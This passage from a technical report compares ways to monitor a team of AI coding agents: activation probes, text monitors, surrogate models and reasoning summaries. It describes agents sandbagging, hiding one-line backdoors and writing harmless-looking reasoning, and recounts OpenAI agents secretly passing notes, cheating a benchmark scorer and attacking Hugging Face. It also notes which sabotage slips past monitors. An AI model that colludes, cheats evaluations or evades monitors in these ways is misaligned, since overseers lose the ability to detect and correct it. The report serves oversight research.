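| Gap between the two answers' log-probabilities | 0.92–0.96 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| The model's own reply to the question, without training | 0.64–0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Original access raised the AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best of the three rereadings, roughly the difference between misranking three pairs in 100 and misranking four. The advantage was fairly consistent, and it could plausibly be zero only for Gemma-4-12B on the forum posts. Paraphrasing lowered the AUROC by more, between 0.02 and 0.10, so the exact wording matters.

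The advantage was often larger when paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour. For about one forum post in seven, the model's answer without the hint depended on the wording of the post. A monitor that rereads a paraphrase of such a post is evaluating a different decision. The log-probability gap was also much less reliable on these posts, with an AUROC up to 0.275 lower than on the rest.

The company can log the exact text of an open-weight agent, such as the Qwen coder, and later run suspicious sessions through its own copy of the model to recover the activations, even if the hosting service returned none. In a test on Qwen3-14B, monitors trained on an exact replay did about as well as monitors trained on the live run.

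This is much weaker evidence about the closed agents, because the model doing the rereading was always the one that had given the answer. Oldfield and colleagues measured the effect of losing the original activations while keeping the model, but the deployer of a closed model has neither. The last two rows are closer to the company's position. The company can calculate the log-probability gap for its GPT-6 Luna search agent, but on code changes that gap was barely better than chance for one model and as good as the trained monitor for the other. It can only question the Claude planner, and on code changes questioning the model was close to guessing.

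A trained classifier that reads only text might do better than these two rows, but Oldfield and colleagues did not test one. They cite studies in which activations gave no consistent improvement over text alone. We therefore can't tell from the table how much the deployer of a closed model loses.

### Can an open model stand in for a closed one?

The company could have an open-weight surrogate reread Claude's transcripts. This helps only if the surrogate responds to the same parts of the text as Claude does. Chlenski and colleagues tested how far that holds for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each of 3,270 questions, they calculated each model's log-odds:

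ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

Their measure of agreement on answers is r², the share of the variation in one model's log-odds that a straight-line prediction from the other model's log-odds explains. To measure agreement on reasons, they deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt and recorded how far the log-odds moved:

Δℓ = ℓ(full prompt) − ℓ(prompt without the sentence)

If deleting one sentence from the prompt lowers a model's probability of "yes" from 90% to 60%, the log-odds fall from 2.2 to 0.4, so that sentence counts for 1.8. Two models' agreement on reasons is the r² between their changes in log-odds across more than 27,000 deletions.

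For pairs of one open and one closed model, the median was 0.67 for answers and 0.40 for reasons. The best pair reached 0.56 for reasons and the worst 0.03. Even a well-chosen surrogate therefore misses nearly half of the variation in the closed model's reasons.

Chlenski and colleagues conclude that models which agree on an answer often disagree on why, but the size of the gap between the two kinds of agreement is a little misleading. Most models lean towards the right answer, which raises agreement on answers without showing any finer similarity. When the researchers separated the questions by whether the right answer was yes or no, median agreement over all eleven models was 0.50 and 0.41 for answers, and 0.43 for reasons in both groups. Agreement was therefore moderate on both measures, though agreement on reasons fell to 0.17 when the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences.

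The company would learn more by deleting sentences from the surrogate's input and watching its answers than by examining its internals. Attention determines how much a model draws on each earlier token as it processes the next one. Average attention was very similar across the open models, with a median r² of 0.90, but it explained only about a thousandth of the variation in what drove the closed models' answers. The best internal measure was how closely a deletion moved the surrogate's activations along the direction that separates "yes" from "no". It reached 0.27, compared with 0.40 for watching how deletions changed the surrogate's answers.

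A surrogate is most useful when the reason for an answer is obvious. On the third of BoolQ prompts where one sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen 2.5-14B named GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time. Picking the sentence that shared the most words was right 63% of the time, and guessing was right 29% of the time. On the other prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time, and its confidence in its own answer did not show when to trust its choice of sentence. This is discouraging for monitoring, because the reasons that matter there are hard to see.

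The company also needs log-probabilities from the closed model to check a surrogate in this way. The planner and the reviewer don't return any, so the company could estimate them by asking the same question many times, but this would cost much more. The study did not test whether a deception probe on a surrogate detects deception by another model. Safety teams would care most about this use, but the low agreement on reasons makes it doubtful that it would work.

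### Tracing which inputs an agent used

Surrogates do better on the narrower question of which inputs an output used. The search agent's prompt might contain the company's instructions, a bug report from a stranger and some old notes. If the company assumes that every output depends on every input, it soon has to treat all the team's work as untrusted. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a tool to estimate which inputs an output used.

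The surrogate processes the recorded prompt and output once. Each of its layers has several attention heads, which work in parallel and can attend to different parts of the text (Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads across all layers). Sightline records how strongly each head attends to each input as the surrogate processes the output. A logistic regression trained on labelled examples then predicts from these measurements whether the output used that input.

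Xu and colleagues simulated closed models by taking four open-weight models of eight billion parameters or fewer, treating each in turn as closed, and having the other three process its calls as surrogates. They scored the results with macro-F1, which averages accuracy on used and unused inputs and penalises both misses and false alarms. The surrogates scored between 82.1 and 85.7 out of 100, within about four points of what each model achieved on its own calls and 0.4 points lower on average. Marking every input as used scores about 47. With Qwen3-8B as the surrogate, Sightline also beat simple text matching by 14 to 16 points.

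This seems to contradict Chlenski and colleagues, who found attention nearly useless. One difference is that Sightline learns which attention heads matter. When Xu and colleagues averaged the heads in each layer, the score fell by 7 to 14 points.

The other difference is that Sightline's task is easier. An input counts as used if the output visibly reflects it, and three language models label the inputs by reading the text. The right answer can therefore usually be found in the text, and Sightline mainly makes finding it faster and cheaper. It takes up to about 0.2 seconds per call, while one of the labelling models takes about 13 seconds and costs four cents for each input.

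Tracing that takes little compute is still valuable for security. Xu and colleagues tested a Qwen3-8B agent under attack, with a rule that blocks any tool call with side effects if it depends on untrusted input. When they used Sightline to trace these dependencies, none of the 34 attack calls got through. Sightline also removed half of the unnecessary "untrusted" labels that would otherwise block harmless work. But it used the agent's own attention in that test, so the company would have to repeat the test with a surrogate before trusting Sightline with the Claude planner.

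### What reasoning text adds

A monitor that can't read a model's activations may still get its written reasoning, also called its chain of thought (CoT). *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared monitors that read answers, reasoning or activations. The models being monitored answered maths problems and common-sense questions, sometimes with a hint that contained the correct answer. As in the forum task, the monitor had to tell whether the hint had changed the model's answer.

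The table gives the AUROC on datasets that the researchers had not used for training.

| Monitor | Maths, model that reasons first | Maths, model that answers directly | Common sense, model that reasons first | Common sense, model that answers directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every answer that matches the hint | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted to read the reasoning | 0.87 | – | 0.62 | – |
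| Language model trained to read all visible text | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Probe on the answer's activations | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

In maths, the text monitors nearly matched the probe. When the model had relied on the hint, its answer contradicted its last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. On common-sense questions, the model could write a plausible case for whatever the hint suggested, and it chose an option that its reasoning had not mentioned in only 26% of hint-driven cases, compared with 7% of the rest. To confirm that the monitor relied on such mismatches, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from unrelated questions, and the monitor's AUROC on common-sense questions rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

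The coder's work resembles the maths problems, because a fix has to pass tests and a false explanation may not match the code. The reviewer's work is more like the common-sense questions, because a model can find plausible reasons to approve almost any fix. The reviewer's reasoning may therefore look the same whether it judged the code or followed a note.

Probes did best overall, but for one model that reasons in internal states instead of words, the probe scored only 0.53 on the new common-sense questions. All the models had one billion parameters, and the researchers had trained them to rely on hints, so these differences may be larger or smaller in leading models.

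OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) covers much larger models and a wider range of behaviour, including cheating, bias and sabotage, across 13 evaluations. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that read only actions and outputs. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor.

The clearest exception was the set of forum posts that Oldfield and colleagues later used. Reasoning text revealed very little about whether a user's opinion had swayed the model, while activation monitors scored at least 0.96 on the same kind of post. The two teams tested different models, and one had turned reasoning off, so the results are not directly comparable. They do suggest that access to activations matters most when a model goes along with a user without saying so.

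OpenAI's results also predate the current models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra can complete far more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, although its reasoning is still legible. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reports that models rewarded in training for both finishing a task and satisfying a monitor can learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while they misbehave.

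### When the deployer gets only a summary

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) has the best available evidence on how much a summary helps a monitor. METR gave agents a main task, such as finding a figure on Wikipedia, and a secret side task, such as installing software with a known security hole. Monitors read the transcript without knowing about the side task. METR set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of harmless runs.

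| Agent | Caught without reasoning | Caught with reasoning | Form of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% | 80% | Raw |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% | Summarised |

Giving monitors GPT-5's raw reasoning removed more than half of their misses, while giving them summaries of Claude's reasoning removed about a fifth. Summaries may leave out most of what a monitor needs, or the cases monitors missed with Claude may have been harder, since they already caught it more often from its actions. METR points out that the two agents' runs are not directly comparable, and it did not test both raw and summarised reasoning from the same model.

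The company could run that test itself because it has the Qwen coder's full reasoning. It could have another model summarise that reasoning, then compare how many planted flaws a monitor catches with the full version and with the summary.

An ideal monitor would never prefer a summary to the original reasoning, because a summary made from the reasoning and the prompt can't contain more about the output than they do. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) describes ideal monitors using the quantity I(Z; O | X), which is how much the reasoning Z reveals about the output O to someone who already knows the prompt X. Real monitors have limits, so a weak one might do better with a good summary. In METR's tests, long reasoning sometimes overflowed the older monitors' input, and GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't process 23% of its runs.

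Asking the agent to explain itself is a poor replacement for reading its hidden reasoning. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compared reasoning in a model's private channel with reasoning in its visible reply. The researchers had models sandbag (deliberately underperform) and told them that a monitor was watching. Claude Sonnet 4 sandbagged undetected in 47% of cases when it reasoned in its reply and 8% when it reasoned in the private channel.

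Follow-up questions are also less useful when a model's reasoning is hidden. OpenAI found that asking a model afterwards whether it had done something "sketchy" made it easier to monitor, mainly because the monitor could read the reasoning behind the reply. The reply alone helped less, and from a closed model the company gets only the reply and perhaps another summary of its reasoning.

A summary also hides whether the reasoning is worth monitoring. According to Davies and Bearman, a reasoning monitor depends on the model needing written reasoning for complex work, and on that text being readable and reflecting what the model computed. The monitor must also catch harm in the text, and do so better than a monitor that sees only actions. The company can test its monitor's performance with planted flaws, but it can't tell from a summary whether the raw text meets the conditions, because a separate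 model could write a tidy summary of garbled or misleading reasoning.

Davies and Bearman want developers to publish a measure for each of these conditions and to give qualified outsiders access to the raw text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published some of the measures, but none has published all of them. The most useful figure for a deployer would be how much a monitor improves when it can read the summaries that customers receive.

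### Which failures leave a trace in text

A monitor that reads only messages and actions does well when the harm takes several visible steps. In METR's tests, GPT-5 as a monitor caught nearly every agent that installed and ran a tool for finding security weaknesses. In most of the runs it missed, the agent did the side task without visible steps and then made one short entry in a notes file.

In one such run, OpenAI's o3-pro had to extract a password from another model while secretly copying a specific phrase into a file. It tried the phrase as a password, then saved it in a list of candidate passwords. Every monitor gave the run a low suspicion score. A one-line backdoor in a long bug fix could get past monitors in the same way.

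Monitors also dismissed suspicious actions they had detected. GPT-4o detected that an agent had run the security tool but classified this as possibly part of the assigned task. More capable monitors made fewer such mistakes. When reasoning was hidden, agents evaded monitors more often as their capability increased relative to the monitor's. A deployer that can't read its agents' reasoning therefore has a stronger reason to pay for a monitor as capable as the agents. METR had not trained its agents to conceal anything, so an agent practised at hiding sabotage would probably be harder to catch.

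Complicated sabotage may be easier to detect than simple sabotage if someone can read the model's reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that a model cannot avoid writing out its reasoning when a task is hard enough. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that monitoring can still fail in such cases.

For the company's team, this suggests the following expectations. They are inferences from the experiments above, since nobody has tested this exact team.

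| Failure | Monitor that reads messages and actions | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The tester downloads and runs an attack tool | Should catch it | A more capable monitor |
| The planner passes on an order from a malicious bug report | Should catch it if the order is recognisable | Tracing which inputs the planner used |
| The coder hides a one-line flaw in a long fix | May miss it | The coder's full reasoning; tests of the code |
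| The reviewer approves a fix because a note told it to | Can't tell from the approval | A second review without the note |
| The search agent deliberately does poor work | Can rarely distinguish it from an honest failure | The same search by another model |

The second review needs no access to the model's internals. Oldfield and colleagues tested whether a note had changed a decision by rerunning the model without it, and the company can do the same through an API. It could send each fix to the Gemini reviewer once with the contributor's comments and once with only the code. Because a model's answers vary between runs, the company should repeat both versions a few times before attributing a changed verdict to the comments. This test reveals only influences that the company can remove from the input. If the reviewer is disposed to approve a certain kind of flaw regardless of the comments,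 it will approve the flaw in both versions.

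## How failures spread in uniform and mixed teams

Most of the evidence so far concerns models that judge something separately. In a team, a failure that starts with one agent can also spread to the others. Mixing model families might slow this spread, because a message that gets one model to misbehave may not work on another. Mixing might also cause new failures if models from different developers misinterpret each other's messages or divide the work badly.

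### The attack on Hugging Face

One of the best-documented cases of a failure spreading between agents involved only OpenAI's models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires a model to break into a program using one specified flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but many found they could leave messages for each other on an internal service that supplied software packages. Hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

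According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began leaving messages during training. On May 8, an agent trying to reach a blocked file accidentally left its own file on the shared service. On May 12, another agent left a note there asking others to upload a file it needed, and by the next day more agents had found such notes and begun writing their own. OpenAI took the service offline on July 5, after an outage, and resumed its tests on July 7 with a fresh copy. Agents had a new message board running by July 8, and they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) dates the start to May 7 and the break-in to July 9, but it came out before OpenAI's full report.

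Published figures for the number of agents differ, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | Agents that OpenAI launched in the July tests |
| About 1,300 | Transcripts that the investigators reviewed |
| About 1,200 | Agents that used the main message board from July 8 to 13 |
| About 700 | Agents that took part in the attack |
| 533 | Agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began |

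Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that "thousands" of agents used the board, which is more than the investigators found.

Few agents refused to take part. Over 90% of the 533 agents joined the attack, most of them soon after one agent had confirmed a way in. At most 53 stayed out, and some of those may have been busy with something else. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, the investigators concluded that ethical concerns "very rarely limited" the agents' behavior, although some agents held back from particular actions. A comment on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, quotes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to participate at all.

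About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models come from OpenAI, so the group was uniform. Both ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

The two models may still have differed in how readily they joined the attack. Of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI selected for mentioning the main board, 122 came from Sol. If Sol accounted for 5% of the 700 attackers, about 30% of its agents on the board joined, compared with about 60% for the internal model. The agents started at different times and had different budgets, so this isn't a fair comparison.

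OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents earlier. One of its teams noticed message-board activity in late May. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on July 16, and the next day OpenAI asked the company whether OpenAI's own data was affected. On July 19, another alarm flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's infrastructure. Investigators linked that activity to the Hugging Face incident on July 20, a week after the break-in had ended.

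Both alarms came from tools that monitor networks and accounts, and neither tool read the agents' messages to each other. OpenAI later tested its auto-review system, in which another model checks actions that need special permission, on some of the agents' runs. In preliminary tests, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

### What near-identical agents had in common

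The agents probably cooperated more easily because they were copies of one model. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents immediately understood messages that seemed to contain too little context, perhaps because the sender and the reader were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. One agent that had nearly used up its budget gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer later coordinated much of the cheating, sending about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

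The agents may also have shared a bad habit before they exchanged any messages. The internal model had trained during the weeks when the earlier message board existed. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, became much more common over one of the training runs behind the model. A failure learned in training doesn't have to spread between copies of a model because they all have it already, but a model from another developer might not have it.

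But the agents shared a situation as well as a model. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents from any developer might have looked for a way to cheat if they faced an impossible task and found others in the same position. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which leading developers' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from a test environment or made up results.

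A failure can also pass from one model to another without any persuasion. On July 19, agents running a different internal OpenAI model, with different later training, regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in shared storage. A Qwen agent could presumably have used it too. The attack shows how quickly a failure can spread among near-identical agents. No mixed group faced the same tasks with the same message board, so the attack doesn't show how much slower the spread would have been in one.

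The software company's agents could leave messages in similar places, since they share a code repository and a store of old bug reports. The OpenAI agents left messages using only folder names. A monitor that reads only the official messages between agents could miss a conversation in either place. The company should therefore count shared storage as a channel when it assesses its monitor's coverage.

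The investigation also shows a risk of having a model read transcripts from its own family. Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that some of the attackers ran on, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacker had described a malicious code change as harmless, and the Sol agent reading the transcript did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second Sol agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators did not catch Sol lying. These findings are a reason to compare readers from several families, but they don't prove that Sol was protecting agents from its own family, since a model from another developer might have been just as charitable.

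### Well-behaved agents in a less careful team

A team can also fail without any agent proposing misconduct. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine, and compared how safe the results were. In each team, a manager split the job into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

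One of the agents' jobs was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that catches at least 95% of cases and keeps the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to miss more cases or exceed the cost limit. Their other job was to write a program that recommends news articles, where the most popular articles were mostly misinformation.

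The table shows how many percentage points the safety score changed when a team did the job instead of a single agent. For the first job, the score is the share of sepsis cases caught, and for the second, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
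| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 | −12 to −17 |

The most capable model had the largest drop on one job and the smallest on the other. A deployer therefore can't predict how a model will behave in a team from how it behaves alone, or even in a team on a different job.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the drop to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder looked after its own part, and often none of them tested the finished program or fixed the harm it would do. On the sepsis job, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams when the analysis adjusted for the model used. The difference shrank to 4 points when it also adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

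That result may be somewhat overstated. Another Claude model labelled these behaviours from the transcripts and had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels. On the news job, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the drop only for Opus 4.7.

Having agents review each other's work, the most obvious remedy, did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Teams did best when the manager wrote down what the finished program had to do to be safe and also put one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change any file. Together, these two measures brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent in nearly every case. The main exception was Opus 4.6 on the news job.

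For the software company, a Gemini reviewer that approves each fix separately may therefore not be enough. Some agent should be responsible for whether the whole product is safe after the fix. But an agent that can edit every file can also do a lot of damage, and giving it that access conflicts with the advice to give each agent only the permissions it needs. The company could let that agent block a release without letting it change the code. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only an agent that could do both, so blocking alone might work less well.

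Mixing model families probably wouldn't solve this problem, because it comes at least partly from how the team divides the work. A Qwen coder given only one part of a job has as little reason to test the whole as a Claude coder does. Some families may take more responsibility than others, but the experiments included only Claude.

### What agents lose by reading each other

The estimates of shared error in earlier sections come mostly from models that had not seen each other's answers. If overseers discuss a case before they vote, their errors could overlap more. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the agents' agreement comes from discussion and how much they would have reached anyway.

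Fadel and colleagues had groups of 25 agents discuss abortion, climate policy, immigration or political ideology for ten rounds. Each agent played a person with a job and a starting opinion, such as a nurse who is strongly in favour. All 25 ran on the same small open-weight model from the Llama, Mistral or Qwen family. Another model, Gemma, rated each agent's opinion from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). The researchers then calculated the variance of the 25 opinions, which is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the group splits evenly between the two extremes.

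For comparison, they ran the same 25 agents from the same first round, but each saw only its own earlier replies. The loss caused by interaction is then:

loss from interaction = final variance alone − final variance in the group

The average variance fell by 0.249, from 0.573 to 0.324, when the agents worked alone, with no contact between them. The table shows the results for three kinds of group.

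| Who reads whom | Final variance | Lost without contact | Lost through interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.075 | 0.249 | 0.249 |
| Two clusters with few links between them | 0.097 | 0.249 | 0.227 |
| About six neighbours each, with a few long-distance links | 0.165 | 0.249 | 0.159 |

When every agent read all the others, half of the loss of variety came from interaction, and the rest would have happened anyway. Of 108 group runs, 98 ended with less variety than the same agents had alone. In 53 runs, every agent that still had an opinion ended up on the same side instead of settling on a compromise.

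Mixing model families could most plausibly reduce the part of the loss that occurs without contact between agents. If all 25 agents run on Llama, they may drift towards Llama's typical outputs. If half run on Qwen, the two halves might drift in different directions. But some of this loss may come from the instructions, because agents were told only in the first round to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion.

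Mixing models may do less to prevent the loss of variance from interaction, since agents from any family can be swayed by what they read. Models seem to differ in how far they are swayed. When all agents read one another, groups lost 98% of their variance on Mistral, 89% on Llama and 71% on Qwen, and no Qwen group reached complete agreement. However, Gemma's readings matched a human's less well for Qwen than for the other two models, so part of that difference may be measurement error.

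Fadel and colleagues also tried three ways of prompting agents to hold on to their views. The best one doubled the final variance, from 0.113 to 0.226, but mostly delayed the collapse by about one round. By the second round, 62–69% of the total fall in the groups' variety had already happened, so an overseer should record its verdict before it reads anyone else's.

These were small models role-playing people on questions with no correct answer. A discussion about whether a fix contains a backdoor is different, because one agent may point to the exact line and convince the others for a good reason. The company can keep that benefit by counting each agent's first verdict as its vote and treating what the agents say afterwards as arguments.

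### Does mixing restore variety?

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared uniform and mixed groups of three agents that discussed a research field and wrote a proposal together. All agents in the uniform groups ran on DeepSeek-V3, while each mixed group had one agent running on DeepSeek-V3, one on GPT-4o and one on Claude Sonnet 4.

To measure variety, the researchers repeated each discussion many times and calculated a Vendi score for the resulting proposals. The score is roughly the number of completely different proposals that would have as much variety as the whole set. For example, 50 proposals with a score of 3 have about as much variety as three completely different ones.

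| Group | All DeepSeek-V3 | Three families | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior experts from different fields | 2.20 | 2.94 | +34% |
| A leader and two collaborators | 2.29 | 2.62 | +15% (not significant) |
| Three first-year PhD students | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4% (not significant) |
| Three first-year PhD students, larger test | 2.76 | 3.40 | +23% |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the first three rows that mixing helps groups in which authority suppresses ideas but adds nothing to groups of equals, which are already varied. The last row contradicts this, and it's the better comparison because both kinds of group wrote 50 proposals in each of the same 20 fields. In the first three rows, the DeepSeek groups covered all 20 fields, while the mixed groups covered only five and wrote 25 proposals in each. Smaller sets of proposals tend to get lower Vendi scores, so those rows may understate the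 benefit of mixing.

The larger test also doesn't show whether the mixture itself helps, because Chen and colleagues compared the mixed groups with groups of DeepSeek agents but not with groups made up entirely of GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. If Claude alone writes more varied proposals than DeepSeek, adding Claude would raise the score even if mixing models had no benefit.

The result also concerns variety between different groups' proposals, so it does not show that agents within a mixed group challenge each other more. In the leader-led discussions, agents began with phrases such as "Building on..." in about 61% of sessions and with open disagreement in fewer than 1%. A reviewer's willingness to disagree matters more than the originality of its ideas. The company could check for this willingness by counting how often its reviewer rejects a fix that the planner has already praised.

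Letting agents write independently before a discussion does not guarantee a varied result. In a controlled test with agents acting as senior researchers, all on DeepSeek-V3, groups that began by writing separately ended with less varied proposals in all 20 fields than groups that talked throughout. The advice to record verdicts first still holds, but those verdicts have to count in the final decision, because later discussion can erase the agents' initial independence.

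### Slower spread against weaker teamwork

The amount that mixing models slows a failure depends partly on how the agents communicate. For example, five agents might work in a chain, each passing its work to the next. Suppose agents from family A accept a harmful request 90% of the time and agents from family B accept it 50% of the time. If the request starts with the first agent and the other four are all from family A, the probability that all four accept it is 0.9⁴, or 66%. If two of the four are from family B, the probability falls to 0.9² × 0.5², or 20%.

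On a message board, all four agents read the request directly, so a refusal by one doesn't protect the others. An average of 3.6 agents would comply in the uniform team and 2.8 in the mixed one. Mixing models cuts the spread by about two-thirds in the chain but by less than a quarter on the board.

In this invented example, a chain entirely of family B would do better still, at about 6%, because B is harder to persuade. Mixing is the best choice only if each family resists requests that the other accepts, or if the deployer doesn't know which family is more resistant. Mixing gains nothing if the same requests persuade both families equally often.

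However, mixed teams may work together less well. Agents strayed from their roles somewhat more often in Maliha and colleagues' mixed teams, and some of Wang and colleagues' strong-weak pairs did worse than two weak models. Neither result isolates the effect of changing model families, because other things changed too. Misunderstandings between agents are also usually easier to notice than failures they share, because the work stops or a test fails.

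Combining models can also create a security risk. Srinivasan and colleagues cite work by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showing that an attacker can combine individually safe models to complete harmful tasks that none of them completes reliably alone. A mixed team gives an attacker more such combinations to try.

None of these studies compares misconduct in mixed and uniform teams under the same conditions. Srinivasan and colleagues and Fadel and colleagues used one model per team, and Chen and colleagues measured ideas, not misconduct. The attack on Hugging Face had no mixed team for comparison. Mixing model families could plausibly slow the spread of misconduct or make misconduct worse, but neither effect has been tested.

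The software company could run its own small test by having the planner ask the other agents to skip a required security check and recording which of them comply, object or pass the request on. Repeating the test with one model changed at a time, and then with all five agents using models from the same family, would show whether the mixture matters or whether one particular model accounts for most of the resistance.

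## Four ways to monitor one team, compared with numbers

Suppose the software company's five agents take 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful. The three agents on closed models take 60 of the harmful actions, and the two on open-weight models take 40. A text monitor, which reads messages and actions, misses 20% of harmful actions, and a probe misses 15%. These numbers and the results calculated from them are illustrative.

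The calculation also uses error correlations of 0.36 for two text monitors from one family, 0.26 for two from different families, and 0.28 for a text monitor and a probe. All three are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured between pairs of probes judging factual claims. Applying them to text monitors is a guess, and the 0.28 has the least support because the researchers did not report how strongly a text monitor's errors correlate with a probe's.

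### Expected misses

If either of two monitors can raise the alarm, a harmful action gets through only when both miss it. By the false-agreement formula given earlier, a text monitor and a probe both miss 7.0% of the harmful actions that both can read (0.2 × 0.15 + 0.28 × 0.4 × 0.357 = 0.070, where 0.4 and 0.357 are the standard deviations of their errors).

| Layout | Calculation | Expected misses |
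|---|---|---|
| One text monitor | 100 × 0.2 | 20 |
| Two text monitors, one family | 100 × (0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16) | 9.8 |
| Two text monitors, different families | 100 × (0.04 + 0.26 × 0.16) | 8.2 |
| One text monitor on everyone, probes on the open-weight agents | 60 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.07 | 14.8 |
| Closed models replaced, one text monitor and probes on everyone | 100 × 0.07 | 7.0 |

With these inputs, extending the probes from two agents to all five prevents 7.8 misses, while choosing the second text monitor from another family prevents only 1.6. Even perfect probes on the coder and the tester would leave 12 misses, because only one monitor would be watching the planner, the reviewer and the search agent.

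The company could close that gap without replacing its closed models by putting a second text monitor from another model family on the three closed agents and keeping the probes on the other two. That leaves 60 × 0.082 + 40 × 0.07, or 7.7 misses, which is nearly as good as probes on all five agents. Probing a surrogate model would work less well, since a surrogate often responds to different parts of the text than the closed model does.

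### The price of a second monitor

If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 harmless actions, one monitor raises 99 false alarms. Two monitors raise 99 if they flag exactly the same actions and 198 if they never flag the same one. If their false alarms also had a correlation of 0.26, the two would raise about 172.

A second text monitor from another family catches about 12 more harmful actions but raises up to 99 more false alarms, or about eight extra reviews per additional catch. The number of reviews is this low only because 100 actions, 1% of the total, are harmful in this example. If only ten were harmful, each additional catch would require up to 84 reviews.

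Instead of adding a second monitor, the company could lower the first monitor's threshold and use the same number of reviews to check the extra flags. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) gave agents a secret side task alongside their normal work and had monitors score every step. For three of the text monitors, allowing about 2% false alarms instead of 1% removed 22–33% of the misses. The same improvement here would cut the 20 misses to between 13 and 16, so a second monitor still looks like the better use of the reviewers' time.

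False alarms are more disruptive if a single one can stop a whole task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of steps will flag 40% of harmless ten-step tasks, if its errors on different steps are independent. At 1% per step, one monitor will flag about 10% of these tasks, and two will flag up to 18%. The company might accept 198 false alarms a day but reject a team that stops on nearly one bug fix in five.

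Probes add little to computing costs. In Gao's test on a small Qwen model, capturing the activations added no measurable delay to single requests. Switching to models that allow activations to be captured costs more.

Closed models also sometimes refuse to act as monitors. When Hollinsworth and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to score the steps of a Qwen agent, Anthropic's safety filter blocked about half of the harmful steps and 5% of the harmless ones. Treating each refusal as an alarm is sensible because refusals are much more common on harmful steps, but it would raise false alarms on at least 5% of harmless steps, five times the 1% allowance.

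### Changing one input at a time

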